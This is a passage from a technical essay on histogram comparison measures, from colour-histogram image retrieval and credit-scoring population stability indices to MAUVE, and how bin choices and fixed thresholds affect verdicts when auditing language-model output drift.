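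The remedy also fails if the light changes colour, because the three signals then change by different factors. In *Illumination-Invariant Color Object Recognition via Compressed Chromaticity Histograms of Color-Channel-Normalized Images*, Drew, Wei and Li cancelled these factors by first rescaling each signal over the whole picture to a fixed overall size. They also tried fitting the bin boundaries to the data instead of spacing them evenly, but found only a marginal benefit.

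A drift auditor can use the same kind of normalisation, for example by dividing every word count by the version's average. The histogram would then stay the same if every answer grew longer by the same proportion. That helps if the auditor considers length irrelevant, but it prevents the test from detecting longer answers when that is the change that matters.

Swain and Ballard themselves warned that how far a colour can shift unnoticed depends on where it lies in its bin. They would have preferred a range centred on each colour. They also objected that the comparison treats two colours as either matching or not, when the probability that two patches belong to the same object should decline smoothly as their colours diverge.

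They suggested bins shaped like overlapping bell curves, so that a pixel near a boundary would count partly towards both bins. They did not pursue the idea because plain histograms had worked well enough. Later researchers dealt with the problem by changing the distance measure to account for neighbouring bins.

### Why ranking tolerates a change of grid and a drift verdict may not

The number of bins may matter for drift detection even though it hardly mattered for recognising objects by colour. This is an inference from Swain and Ballard's method, since they did not study drift detection.

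Recognition only requires the correct object to score higher than the other 65. A drift test usually has a single score, which it compares with a fixed limit. Splitting bins never brings two histograms closer together, so it lowers all 66 match values or leaves them unchanged. If they fall by similar amounts, the order stays the same. The following numbers are invented:

| | Coarse grid | Fine grid |
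|---|---|---|
| Match value of the correct object | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Match value of its closest rival | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Object ranked first | Correct | Correct |
| Verdict if scores below 0.70 count as drift | No drift | Drift |

Swain and Ballard reported how the percentile changed with the number of bins, but not how the match values changed, so the match values could have fallen substantially.

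They also had far more data than most drift audits have. Each picture had 128 × 90 pixels, or 11,520. If pixels were independent, two samples of that size drawn from the same even distribution over 200 bins would differ by a total variation distance of about 0.07. With 200 responses in each sample, the distance would be about 0.5. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so 0.07 is only a rough guide, but an auditor with a few hundred responses can't use such fine grids as freely.

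Swain and Ballard also described a faster version of the method that compared only the fullest bins of each new picture. With ten bins, it identified all 32 objects correctly, better than the full comparison. They suggested that the small bins contained mostly noise. In a drift test, however, a small bin may hold the most important change, such as a dangerous answer that has risen from one in 1,000 responses to five in 1,000.

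Biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces or other traits, has the same two tasks. Identification ranks the stored people by similarity to a new sample, while verification accepts or rejects a single claimed identity by comparing its similarity score with a limit. *Can a "poor" verification system be a "good" identification system?* (DeCann and Ross, 2012) showed that a system can do well at either task and badly at the other. Suppose one face scores 0.8 against the correct person and 0.6 against the closest wrong one, while a second face, in a blurred photo, scores 0.5 against the correct person and 0.3 against the closest wrong one. Ranking identifies both correctly, but any limit low enough to accept the second face's correct match at 0.5 also accepts the first face's wrong match at 0.6.

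Modern image-matching networks have this problem too. *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss* found that different image classes need different thresholds to reach similar accuracy, and that methods which improve accuracy often make the thresholds less consistent.

A fixed limit on intersection can fail badly for colour histograms of video. In *Comparison of Distance Measures for Video Copy Detection*, Hampapur and Bolle (2001) compared six digital copies of two pictures, one of a face and one of some men, on a 16 × 16 × 16 grid. Copies of the same picture had intersections between 0.22 (for two copies of the face in different video formats) and 0.54, while copies of different pictures had intersections between 0.20 and 0.46, so no limit could separate the two groups. Ranking by intersection was also unreliable, because the closest match was clearly another copy of the same picture for only three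 of the six copies.

Detecting cuts in films is closer to drift detection, because a program compares each frame with the next and decides whether the scene has changed. Yusoff, Christmas and Kittler (2000), in *Video Shot Cut Detection Using Adaptive Thresholding*, found that a single threshold could be far too high or far too low for unusual material such as cartoons or sports. The difference between frames of the same scene varies from scene to scene, so they set the threshold from the differences between nearby frames. This considerably improved all four measures they tested, including a histogram comparison. A null test gives a drift auditor a similar baseline if it uses the same grid and sample size as the real comparison.

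Other work on film cuts suggests that the number of bins matters less than the limit. In *Blink*, Brachmann and Hermes reviewed earlier methods, which used between 24 and 256 bins. They concluded that no number was clearly good or bad, but that slight changes to the limit often altered the results significantly. They then tested several methods on six action films with 14,608 transitions between shots. Using limits that adapted to nearby frames, intersection achieved a best F1 score (a combined measure of missed cuts and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.87, whether it used 180 colour bins or 256 grey-level bins. The best limit was 5.5 standard deviations below the local average for the colour histograms and 8 for the grey ones.

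The two histograms performed about equally well, but only with different limits. They also differed in whether they recorded colour, so the number of bins may not be why they needed different limits. A cut usually replaces the whole picture, which makes it easy to detect on almost any grid. A silent update to a language model may move only a few per cent of its responses to a different bin, and the choice of grid then has much more influence on whether the test detects it.

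## 1995 to 2007: distances that take account of neighbouring bins

Suppose an analyst scores every answer for flattery on a scale from 0 to 10 and uses ten bins of width 1. All of the old version's scores fall in the first bin. If all of the new version's scores fall in the second bin, the histogram intersection is 0. It is also 0 if they all fall in the tenth bin, even though the scores have moved nine times as far. Total variation distance and chi-square don't distinguish the two changes either, because they compare each bin only with the same bin of the other histogram.

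This mattered in image search, where a small change of light can move a shade of red into the next bin. Swain and Ballard had noticed the problem in 1991 but did not solve it. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, distinguish bin-by-bin measures, such as intersection, from cross-bin measures, which also compare different bins. Rubner and Tomasi, in *Perceptual Metrics for Image Database Navigation*, show two grey-level histograms that differ only by a shift of one bin. The absolute differences between their bins add up to 2, the maximum, while those for a pair that looks less alike add up to only 1.

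### The quadratic-form distance

One repair is to give the formula a table of similarities between bins. If aᵢⱼ is the similarity of bins i and j, the quadratic-form distance is

distance = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(pⱼ − qⱼ) aᵢⱼ ).

Niblack and colleagues suggested it for colour search in 1993, with the similarities

aᵢⱼ = 1 − dᵢⱼ / d_max,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two bins and d_max is the largest such distance on the grid. A bin then has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the bin farthest away.

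In the flattery example, d_max is 9. When all the answers move from bin i to bin j, the formula reduces to √(2dᵢⱼ/9). This gives 0.47 for a move of one bin and 1.41 for a move of nine, so the two changes no longer have the same distance.

It has a bias, however. Let Fₖ be the difference between the two versions' cumulative shares, that is, their shares of answers in bins 1 to k. For ten bins in a row, the distance works out as

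distance = √( (2/9) Σ Fₖ² ).

Squaring makes many small differences count for less than one large one. Suppose the old answers were spread evenly over the first nine bins and every answer moved up one bin. The distance would be 0.16, a third of the earlier 0.47, although every answer moved just as far. Rubner and colleagues report that Stricker and Orengo found a similar fault in image search in 1995. The quadratic form overestimated the similarity of pictures without a dominant colour, so searches returned pictures that did not match.

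The formula is also slow on fine grids, because it multiplies every bin's difference by every other's. With 4,096 bins, that is nearly 17 million products for each pair of pictures. In *Efficient Color Histogram Indexing for Quadratic Form Distance Functions* (1995), Hafner and colleagues found simpler distances that never exceed the full distance. A program can use these to discard most pictures, then calculate the full distance only for the rest.

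### The earth mover's distance

Gaspard Monge asked in 1781 how to move material with the least total effort. Rubner and colleagues applied this transport problem to image search. One histogram represents piles of earth and the other represents holes, and the earth mover's distance is the least work needed to fill the holes.

Let fᵢⱼ be the share of answers that a transport plan moves from bin i to bin j. The work is

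Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ.

No fᵢⱼ may be negative, the shares leaving bin i must add up to pᵢ, and the shares arriving in bin j must add up to qⱼ. Finding the optimal plan is a linear programming problem that efficient algorithms can solve.

When the bins lie in a row, no search for a plan is necessary. Fₖ is the net share of answers that has to cross the boundary between bins k and k + 1, and each crossing costs one bin width, so

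earth mover's distance = Σ |Fₖ|, in bin widths.

In the flattery example, the distance is 1 for the move to the second bin and 9 for the move to the tenth. If the answers are spread over nine bins and all move up by one bin, the distance is also 1.

The formula also works when answers move in opposite directions. In the earlier four-bin example, the shares went from 25% each to 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. The cumulative differences are 0.15, 0, −0.15 and 0, so the distance is 0.30 bin widths, or 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only two bins, split at 0.50, both this distance and the total variation distance are 0.

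The remedy is to use narrower bins, and the earth mover's distance removes the main drawback of doing so. The following table gives the average distance between two samples of 200 responses from the same unchanged model, if its scores are spread evenly over the scale:

| Bins | Total variation distance | Earth mover's distance, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.030 |
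| 50 | 0.28 | 0.031 |

Total variation distance rises sevenfold as the number of bins goes from 2 to 50, while the earth mover's distance levels off. Chance differences between neighbouring bins add little to the latter, because the surplus only has to move to a nearby bin.

Narrow bins also make the position of the boundaries less important to the earth mover's distance. In an earlier example, 60 of 200 scores moved from 0.49 to 0.51, across a boundary at 0.50. The intersection is 0.70 both with two bins and with bins 0.02 wide. The earth mover's distance falls from 0.15 to 0.006, which is the true average movement across all 200 scores. In general, sorting values into equal bins can change this distance by at most one bin width.

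When only one quantity is measured, the analyst doesn't need bins. If the two samples are the same size, the analyst can compute the distance by sorting both, pairing values of the same rank, and averaging the gaps within each pair.

### The pyramid match

When each response has several measurements, the bins have no single order, so the cumulative formula no longer applies. The exact solution becomes slow because its running time grows with the cube of the number of points. *The Pyramid Match Kernel* (Grauman and Darrell, 2005) approximates it by calculating plain histogram intersections on a series of grids, each with bins twice as wide as the last.

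Two points match on the first grid where they share a bin. If Iᵢ is the intersection on grid i, starting with i = 0 for the narrowest bins, the number of new matches is Iᵢ − Iᵢ₋₁ (with I₋₁ = 0). A match found only in wide bins may join points that are far apart, so it gets less weight:

similarity = Σ (Iᵢ − Iᵢ₋₁) / 2ⁱ.

In Grauman and Darrell's illustration, the intersections on three grids are 2, 4 and 5 points, so the new matches are 2, 2 and 1. The similarity is 2 + 1 + 0.25 = 3.25.

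For shares, the sum is a weighted average of the intersections. The grid with the narrowest bins gets half the weight, the next gets a quarter, and so on, with the remainder going to the grid with the widest bins. The four-quarter example has intersections of 0.70 with four bins, 1 with two and 1 with one, so its similarity is 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.85. A single grid would have given either 0.70 or 1.

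In the flattery example, the first and second bins merge as soon as the width doubles, so their similarity is ½. The first and tenth bins merge only at width 16, so their similarity is 1/16, or about 0.06. But the eighth and ninth bins also merge only at width 16, because a boundary separates them on every narrower grid. A move from the eighth bin to the ninth therefore gets the same score as a move from the first to the tenth.

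Grauman and Darrell reduce this effect by summing the results of several pyramids whose bins start at random points. Averaged over all starting points, a one-bin move gives a similarity of about 0.33 wherever it happens, and a nine-bin move gives about 0.04.

| Measure | First bin to second | Eighth bin to ninth | First bin to tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram intersection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic-form distance | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
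| Earth mover's distance | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Pyramid match, one starting point | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Pyramid match, average over starting points | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Intersection and the pyramid match measure similarity, so a high value means little change. The other two measure distance.

In 10,000 comparisons between sets of random points in two dimensions, a single pyramid's approximation differed from the optimal matching by less than 9% on average. In a longer paper with the same title, Grauman and Darrell (2007) proved a guarantee for a version that adds up distances instead of similarities. Its total is never below the optimum, and its average over random starting points is at most the optimum multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of dimensions and the logarithm of the range.

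They designed the method for cluttered pictures, so it does not count the surplus when one set has more points than the other. The original earth mover's distance does the same. A drift analyst should therefore convert counts to shares first, as with the 1991 match value.

### Experiments with pictures

*Empirical Evaluation of Dissimilarity Measures for Color and Texture*, by Puzicha, Buhmann and colleagues, contains the experiment closest to a drift test. They drew 16 random sets of 4 to 64 pixels from each of 94 photographs and checked how often each of nine measures could match a set with others from the same photograph. Two sets from one photograph differ only by chance, like two samples from an unchanged model. They tested most measures with 4 to 256 bins, but used at most 32 for the earth mover's distance because it took so long to compute.

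The earth mover's distance did exceptionally well on small samples, even with very few bins, where other measures did poorly. It had one advantage in the comparison, because its bins were fitted to each set while the other measures shared a fixed grid. Chi-square and the divergences related to Kullback–Leibler performed best on large samples. The largest number of bins worked best for histograms of all three colour axes together, but the choice of bins hardly mattered for separate histograms of each axis.

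Puzicha and colleagues also used a program to divide each of 100 images into its five textures. With a separate histogram for each texture measurement, chi-square had a median error of 8.1%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest |Fₖ| and so takes some account of neighbouring bins, had a median error of 10.8%. Using joint histograms with bins fitted to each image reduced the error for chi-square to 6.6%. They concluded that no measure was best for every task.

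Rubner and colleagues tested the effect of bin size by searching 20,000 photographs for red cars and for brown horses on green fields, once with 130 usable colour bins and once with 719. For the horses, chi-square beat the earth mover's distance on the coarse grid, but the earth mover's distance beat every other histogram measure on the fine one. They argue that the centres of wide bins are too far apart for the distance between them to mean much, while narrow bins separate similar colours, which a bin-by-bin measure then cannot match. They got their best results without a fixed grid, by describing each picture as clusters of its own colours (about nine on average) and comparing the clusters with the earth mover's distance.

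A study with human judges came out differently. Van den Broek, Kisters and Vuurpijl, in *The utilization of human color categorization for content-based image retrieval*, compared grids of 11, 64, 166 and 4,096 bins. The 11 bins were the basic colour categories, such as red, brown and pink, with boundaries based on how 26 people had sorted 216 colours. Twelve judges then rated about 1,680 searches of a collection of 60,000 images. Each search returned 15 pictures, and the judges marked the relevant ones and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. The average scores were as follows:

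| Bins | Intersection | Quadratic form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.78 | 3.44 |
| 64 | 4.41 | 3.56 |
| 166 | 4.65 | 3.61 |
| 4,096 | 5.14 | too slow to run |

Plain intersection improved with more bins and clearly beat the quadratic form with 64 and 166 bins. With 11 bins, the two did not differ significantly. Accounting for neighbouring bins therefore does not always improve results. The bias towards pictures without a dominant colour may explain why the quadratic form did badly.

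The study cannot isolate the effect of the number of bins, because the grids also divided different colour spaces, and the 11-bin grid separated black, white and grey only crudely. Still, intersection surprisingly did best with 4,096 bins, despite Rubner and colleagues' warning about fine grids. One possible reason is that a collection of 60,000 images often contains a few that match closely even on a fine grid, and a search needs only 15. A drift test, by contrast, has only one pair of histograms to compare.

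### Choosing the distance between bins

Cross-bin measures make the verdict less dependent on the choice of bins, but the analyst has to decide how far apart the bins are. The difference in words is an obvious choice for word counts, while categories such as answering, hedging and refusing have no natural distance between them.

In the three-outcome example, 10 percentage points moved from answers to refusals. Another change might move 20 points from answers to hedges. If hedging lies halfway between answering and refusing, one step from each, both changes have an earth mover's distance of 0.20. If all three outcomes are one step apart, the first change scores 0.10 and the second 0.20. With this equal spacing, the earth mover's distance is the same as the total variation distance, so the analyst gains nothing by using it.

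Even when the distance between bins is obvious, as it is for word counts, the earth mover's distance can be small for a change that matters. Suppose 5% of a model's answers were spread evenly from 20 to 26 words, and the new version replaces them all with a stock refusal of exactly 23 words. The earth mover's distance between the two versions is less than a tenth of a word. Histogram intersection with one-word bins would show the new spike much more clearly.

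### Rare severe changes and common trivial ones

The earth mover's distance is the share of answers that move multiplied by how far they move. It can therefore be smaller for a rare, severe change than for a common, trivial one. Suppose the old flattery scores are spread evenly within the first bin. If 1% of the answers move nine bins, the distance is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. If every answer moves a tenth of a bin, it is 0.10. The answers that moved nine bins might now endorse a user's delusion, while nobody would notice a shift of a tenth of a bin.

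Rubner and colleagues sometimes used a distance between bins that levels off:

d = 1 − e^(−α × distance).

This stops a few very different colours from dominating the comparison of two otherwise similar pictures. For drift detection it makes the problem worse. With α = 1 per bin width, the rare change scores 0.01 and the common one 0.06. Squaring the distance between bins has the opposite effect, with scores of 0.81 for the rare change and 0.10 for the common one.

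Pele and Werman, in *The Quadratic-Chi Histogram Distance Family*, tackled a related problem. They argued that differences between large bins often matter less than differences between small ones, which neither the quadratic form nor the earth mover's distance takes into account. Their remedy combines the quadratic form with chi-square. Before applying the similarity table, it divides each bin's difference by a power of the total in that bin and in similar bins. The table below uses the square root for this power, and Niblack's formula for the similarities:

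| Measure | 1% of answers move nine bins | Every answer moves a tenth of a bin |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic-form distance | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Earth mover's distance, levelling off | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Earth mover's distance, squared | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic-chi distance | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Only the last two measures rank the rare change higher, and they are more sensitive to chance for the same reason. With 200 responses per version, 1% is two answers. A single stray answer in the tenth bin would give a quadratic-chi distance of about 0.07, twice the score for moving every answer a tenth of a bin. An analyst worried about a particular kind of rare answer can give it its own bin, collect enough responses to see it several times, and compare the two versions' counts directly.

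## Credit scoring and model monitoring: the population stability index and its fixed thresholds

Banks use histogram comparisons to check whether the mix of loan applicants has changed. A scorecard is a model that adds up points for an applicant's income, debts and other attributes, then converts the total into a probability of default. Default usually means missing three payments within a year, so the bank must wait about that long to learn whether its predictions were right. In the meantime, it can check whether today's applicants resemble the development sample, the earlier customers whose records it used to build the scorecard.

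This check can give early warning that the applicants have changed, but it can't show why they changed or whether the predictions have become worse (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*).

Scorecards already contain bins. Their developers group incomes, for example, into bands of borrowers with a similar risk of default, and often sort the predicted probabilities into groups of similar size, with ten becoming a common choice. The software described in Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* still uses ten bins where possible, each with about 10% of the reference data.

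The usual measure of change is the population stability index (PSI). *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces its name and fixed thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 required no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 called for investigation, and a value above 0.25 meant the bank might have to rebuild the model. Banks commonly label these ranges green, amber and red. Lewis did not derive the thresholds from a statistical test, and they are the same for 50 applicants as for a million.

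Yurdakul (2018) notes in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that a high PSI may lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the US Federal Reserve.

The limits have since spread to other kinds of model monitoring. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system for detecting unusual ship movements, reports drift in an input if its PSI reaches 0.25, or if its PSI reaches 0.1 and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is significant at the 5% level.

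### The sum of two divergences

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which distribution comes first. PSI adds the divergences in both directions:

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = PSI.

The step works because ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is the negative of ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). On a fixed grid, the PSI is therefore the same whichever version comes first. But if the analyst takes the bin boundaries from the percentiles of the reference sample, swapping the samples moves the boundaries and can change the PSI.

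The difference in shares and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no bin can cancel another. The contributions in the three-outcome example from the start are as follows:

| Outcome | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Hedges | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Refuses | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.069 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.085 |

The shares of answers and refusals both changed by 10 percentage points, but refusals contribute more than four times as much to the index because their share doubled. The total is still below 0.10, so a model that refuses twice as often as before passes under Lewis's limits.

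### How large PSI gets when nothing has changed

When a bin's two shares are close, the logarithm of their ratio is approximately their difference divided by their average. PSI is then approximately the sum over all bins of the squared difference divided by the average share, which is the two-sample chi-square statistic without its factor for sample size.

Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo used this connection to find the distribution of PSI for an unchanged population. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, restates their result. With n cases in one sample, m in the other and k bins, PSI approximately follows

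(1/n + 1/m) × a chi-square variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

Its average is therefore (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m). The table shows what this means for Lewis's limits:

| Cases on each side | Bins | Average PSI | Limit for a 5% test | Chance of exceeding 0.10 | Chance of exceeding 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 30 | 0.29 | 0.43 | nearly 100% | 68% |
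| 1,000 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.034 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.003 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

With 200 cases on each side, an unchanged population is usually green with 10 bins and usually red with 30. PSI for an unchanged population tends to fall as the samples grow, so larger samples may need lower limits. Minitab gives the opposite advice, warning that PSI tends to increase with sample size and suggesting that larger samples may need higher limits.

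Because the three-outcome example has three bins and 200 responses per version, the limit for a 5% test is 0.06. Its PSI of 0.085 is therefore statistically significant (p = 0.014), although it counts as green.

If the reference sample is so large that its shares are practically exact, the 1/n term is negligible. Analysts should keep the term when both samples are small. Ba calculates that dropping it with five bins and samples of equal size raises the false-positive rate of a 5% test to about 31%.

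Simulations confirm that the fixed limits cause false alarms in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues drew a million samples of 50 cases from an unchanged population and compared each sample with the population's exact shares in ten bins. The PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of the samples. The chi-square approximation predicts about 19%, so it somewhat understates the false alarm rate when bins hold only five cases on average.

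They also simulated a changed population with a true PSI of 0.10. The measured PSI reached the red limit of 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 cases and in 0.03% of samples of 500. The low rate in the larger samples is expected, since the true PSI is well below the limit. But a small bank would often rebuild its model after a change that a large bank would only investigate.

Monitoring many attributes every day makes false alarms more likely. In an experiment with 14 attributes from a standard dataset about personal income, Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew each day's batch from the unchanged reference data. With ten bins and an alarm limit of 0.2, the average number of days with an alarm was:

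| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

These numbers are higher than the chi-square approximation predicts, which is about 7 days at 100 cases with a large reference sample and 14 independent attributes. Nearly empty bins may explain the gap. The experiment therefore supports the claim that small batches cause trouble more strongly than the claim that 200 cases are always enough.

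### Changes that stay below the limits in large samples

Suppose a bank compares two samples of 10,000 cases each, using ten bins that each hold 10% of the first sample. In the second sample, five bins rise to 13% each and the other five fall to 7% each. The PSI is 0.093, about fifty times the average for an unchanged population, but it still falls in the green band. At least 15% of the cases would have to change bins to produce this shift.

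Changes in rare outcomes are especially easy to miss. If a model's refusals rise from 1% to 5% of responses and all other responses go into a second bin, the PSI is only 0.066.

Replacing 0.10 with the limit for a 5% test would detect both changes, but also many that don't matter, so a bank would still have to decide how much change it can tolerate. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank's customers go from 50% male to 50.5%. Few practitioners would consider this change important, and the PSI is about 0.0001, but with 100,000 customers a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives p = 0.0015.

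### Equal-width and quantile bins

Software packages differ in how they place the ten bins. Minitab uses quantile bins, which hold roughly equal shares of the reference data. Arthur's *Population Stability Index (PSI) Metrics*, the documentation for a monitoring tool, specifies equal-width bins between the reference sample's minimum and maximum, typically 10 or 20 of them.

The two methods can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the old scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The equal-width grid divides the range from 20 to 80 into ten bins and puts any scores beyond it into the outermost two. With unlimited data, the PSI would be:

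| Change | Equal-width bins | Quantile bins |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation rises from 10 to 13 | 0.126 | 0.087 |
| Mean rises from 50 to 53 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The wider spread is amber with equal-width bins and green with quantile bins. The difference comes mainly from the extreme scores. Each outermost equal-width bin grows from 0.8% to 3.2% of the scores, and together these two bins contribute more than half of the PSI. Each outermost quantile bin grows only from 10% to 16%, because it combines the extreme scores with many moderate ones.

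This doesn't make equal-width bins better in general. In a sample of 200 old scores, an outermost equal-width bin would hold one or two on average, so much of the PSI would depend on a few scores. Quantile bins avoid this problem in the reference sample, unless many scores are identical.

### Empty bins and small constants

If a bin is empty in one sample but not in the other, the logarithm is infinite and so is the PSI. This happens easily by chance, since a bin with a true share of 1% will be empty in about 13% of samples of 200 cases.

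Automatic binning can produce empty bins in almost every comparison, which prevents the PSI from being finite. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*, which introduced this modified version of the PSI, compared 1,000 values from a normal distribution with 50, 100 or 1,000 values from distributions whose means were up to 2.5 standard deviations away. A standard programming library chose the bins, and only 4 of the 1,800 simulations had no empty bins and thus a finite PSI.

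Leaving out an empty bin solves the arithmetic problem, but it can hide the fact that a whole category has disappeared. Merging the bin with a neighbour changes the grid. A third remedy is to replace zero with a small constant. *Harbormaster*, for instance, treats any share below one in a million as one in a million.

The choice of constant has a surprisingly large effect. If a bin held 1% of the reference sample and is now empty, its contribution to PSI is as follows:

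| Share used instead of zero | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 (half a case in 200) | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 0.046 |
| 0.000001 | 0.092 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.138 |

A smaller constant produces a larger PSI, even though it changes the data less. With the smallest constant in the table, a single empty bin is enough to produce an amber result.

The same thing can happen with the drift-detection code in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The code sorts scores into 30 equal-width bins and adds 0.00000001 to the height of every bin. It then calculates only one of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, with the reference distribution first, and raises an alarm if the result is above 0.10.

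Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, and one bin that held 1% of the reference scores is now empty. The height of a bin is its share divided by its width, so this bin had a height of 0.01 × 30 = 0.3. It contributes

0.01 × ln(0.3 / 0.00000001) ≈ 0.172.

If the missing 1% is spread proportionally over the other bins, those bins subtract about 0.010, leaving a result of 0.16. This triggers the alarm even though 99% of the distribution has kept its shape.

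The alarm also depends on the unit of measurement. If the same scores ran from 0 to 1,000, every bin would be a thousand times wider and its height a thousand times smaller, but the constant would stay the same. The result would be 0.093, which would not trigger an alarm. Adding the constant to shares instead of heights removes this dependence.

Even without empty bins, 30 bins are too many for a limit of 0.10 in small samples. PSI is the sum of two KL divergences, one in each direction, and each is about half of PSI when the distributions are similar. With 200 scores on each side, noise alone would give a single divergence an average of about 0.145.

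### Proposed repairs

The unstable population indicator keeps the PSI formula but spreads one extra case evenly over all the bins before taking logarithms, so the score is always finite. The effect of the extra case shrinks as the samples grow. The paper advises against using one threshold for every application, because how much a change matters depends on the application.

*Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* (Ba and Tom, 2022) recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence for categories. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, so a bin that is empty in only one of them needs no arbitrary constant in place of the zero, and a bin that is empty in both can be left out. For small changes the divergence is about one-eighth of PSI, so multiplying it by eight puts it on roughly the same scale. A bin that falls from 1% to zero then contributes 0.028.

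Tom proposes a measure for numeric data that doesn't use bins. At each value x, it calculates the share of cases below x plus half the share exactly at x for each sample, then takes the difference between the two results. The score is twice the average absolute difference and ranges from 0 to 1. With 200 cases in each sample, it averages about 0.06 when the population hasn't changed. The score reaches its maximum as soon as the samples stop overlapping, whereas the earth mover's distance keeps growing as they move further apart. Tom's suggested limits of 0.15 and 0.30 give warnings about as often as Lewis's and, like his, don't change with sample size.

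The job site Indeed uses a cumulative PSI to compare successive versions of its recommendation models. In *Enhancing Reliability in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Jain and colleagues replace the share in each bin with the combined share of that bin and its neighbours, then apply the PSI formula, so small moves between neighbouring bins count for less. Their motivating example has a PSI of 0.284, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test shows no significant drift (p = 0.173). The PSI may still be right, since a test can miss a real change.

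Their comparison of eight version changes is also inconclusive. PSI ranged from 0.023 to 0.085 and the cumulative version from 0.010 to 0.071, but both measures were highest for the same two changes. All eight would have been green under Lewis's limits.

Chen and colleagues calculate the limit for a 5% test using the variance of ordinary PSI. That variance is too small here because neighbouring totals share bins. With many equally full bins and one neighbour on each side, the true standard deviation is about 45% larger, so their limit would flag an unchanged model about 13% of the time. They also propose setting limits from the scores of past version changes, which avoids this error but assumes that most of those changes were acceptable.

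Potgieter and colleagues use their population resemblance statistic, a chi-square measure, to test whether any bin's share has changed by more than a chosen amount, rather than whether it has changed at all. A second, larger amount separates amber from red. This is closer to what a bank wants to know, but their recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 cases and 20 bins, amber starts at a change equivalent to about 15 cases per bin, or 0.15 percentage points. A fixed tolerance is better for an analyst who wants to ignore trivial changes in large samples.

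### Why PSI remains useful

PSI needs only two lists of shares and a logarithm, so anyone with a spreadsheet can check it. Unlike the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, it also works for categories without a natural order, such as whether customers apply at a branch, online or by phone.

An analyst can also trace a high PSI to particular bins. *Stability monitoring*, the documentation of the open-source package AutoCarver, describes reporting each bin's contribution next to the total. This breakdown would show that refusals account for most of the PSI in the three-outcome example, or that a single empty bin caused an alarm.

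Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest histogram intersection as an even simpler measure for readers without statistical training. PSI is harder to interpret, but banks have used it for decades and can compare a new value with those in their past reports.

Such comparisons work best when the grid, the treatment of empty bins and the sample sizes stay the same. A bank that scores 5,000 applicants every month in the same ten bins can learn a lot when PSI rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

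## 2021 to 2023: sorting the output of language models into bins

A bank can bin credit scores by choosing where to cut the scale, but free text has no scale to cut. Two long responses to the same request rarely match word for word, so if each distinct text had its own bin, histograms of two samples from an unchanged model would have an intersection near 0.

An analyst can make text countable by sorting it into a few outcomes, such as right and wrong, or by having a program group similar texts. The best-known such program is MAUVE, published in 2021. Sorting by outcome is best known from a 2023 comparison of two versions of GPT-4, whose verdict depended heavily on which outcomes the researchers counted.

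### MAUVE: clusters of texts as bins

Krishna Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE to measure how closely a language model's writing resembles human writing. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in full. MAUVE typically compares 5,000 human texts with 5,000 from the model.

The program first feeds every text to a language model, usually GPT-2 large, and records the activations at the end of the text, a list of more than a thousand numbers called the text's embedding. Similar texts tend to have similar embeddings. The program then pools the embeddings from both sources and applies k-means, an algorithm that looks for k centres as close as possible to the texts around them. Finally, the program assigns each text to the cluster of its nearest centre.

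Each cluster is a bin, and there are 500 by default. K-means runs on the pooled texts, so both sources share the same bins. It uses no information about which source each text came from, so a permutation test remains valid.

The last step is to compare the two histograms. Let P be the human shares and Q the model's shares. For every λ between 0 and 1, the program forms the mixture

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

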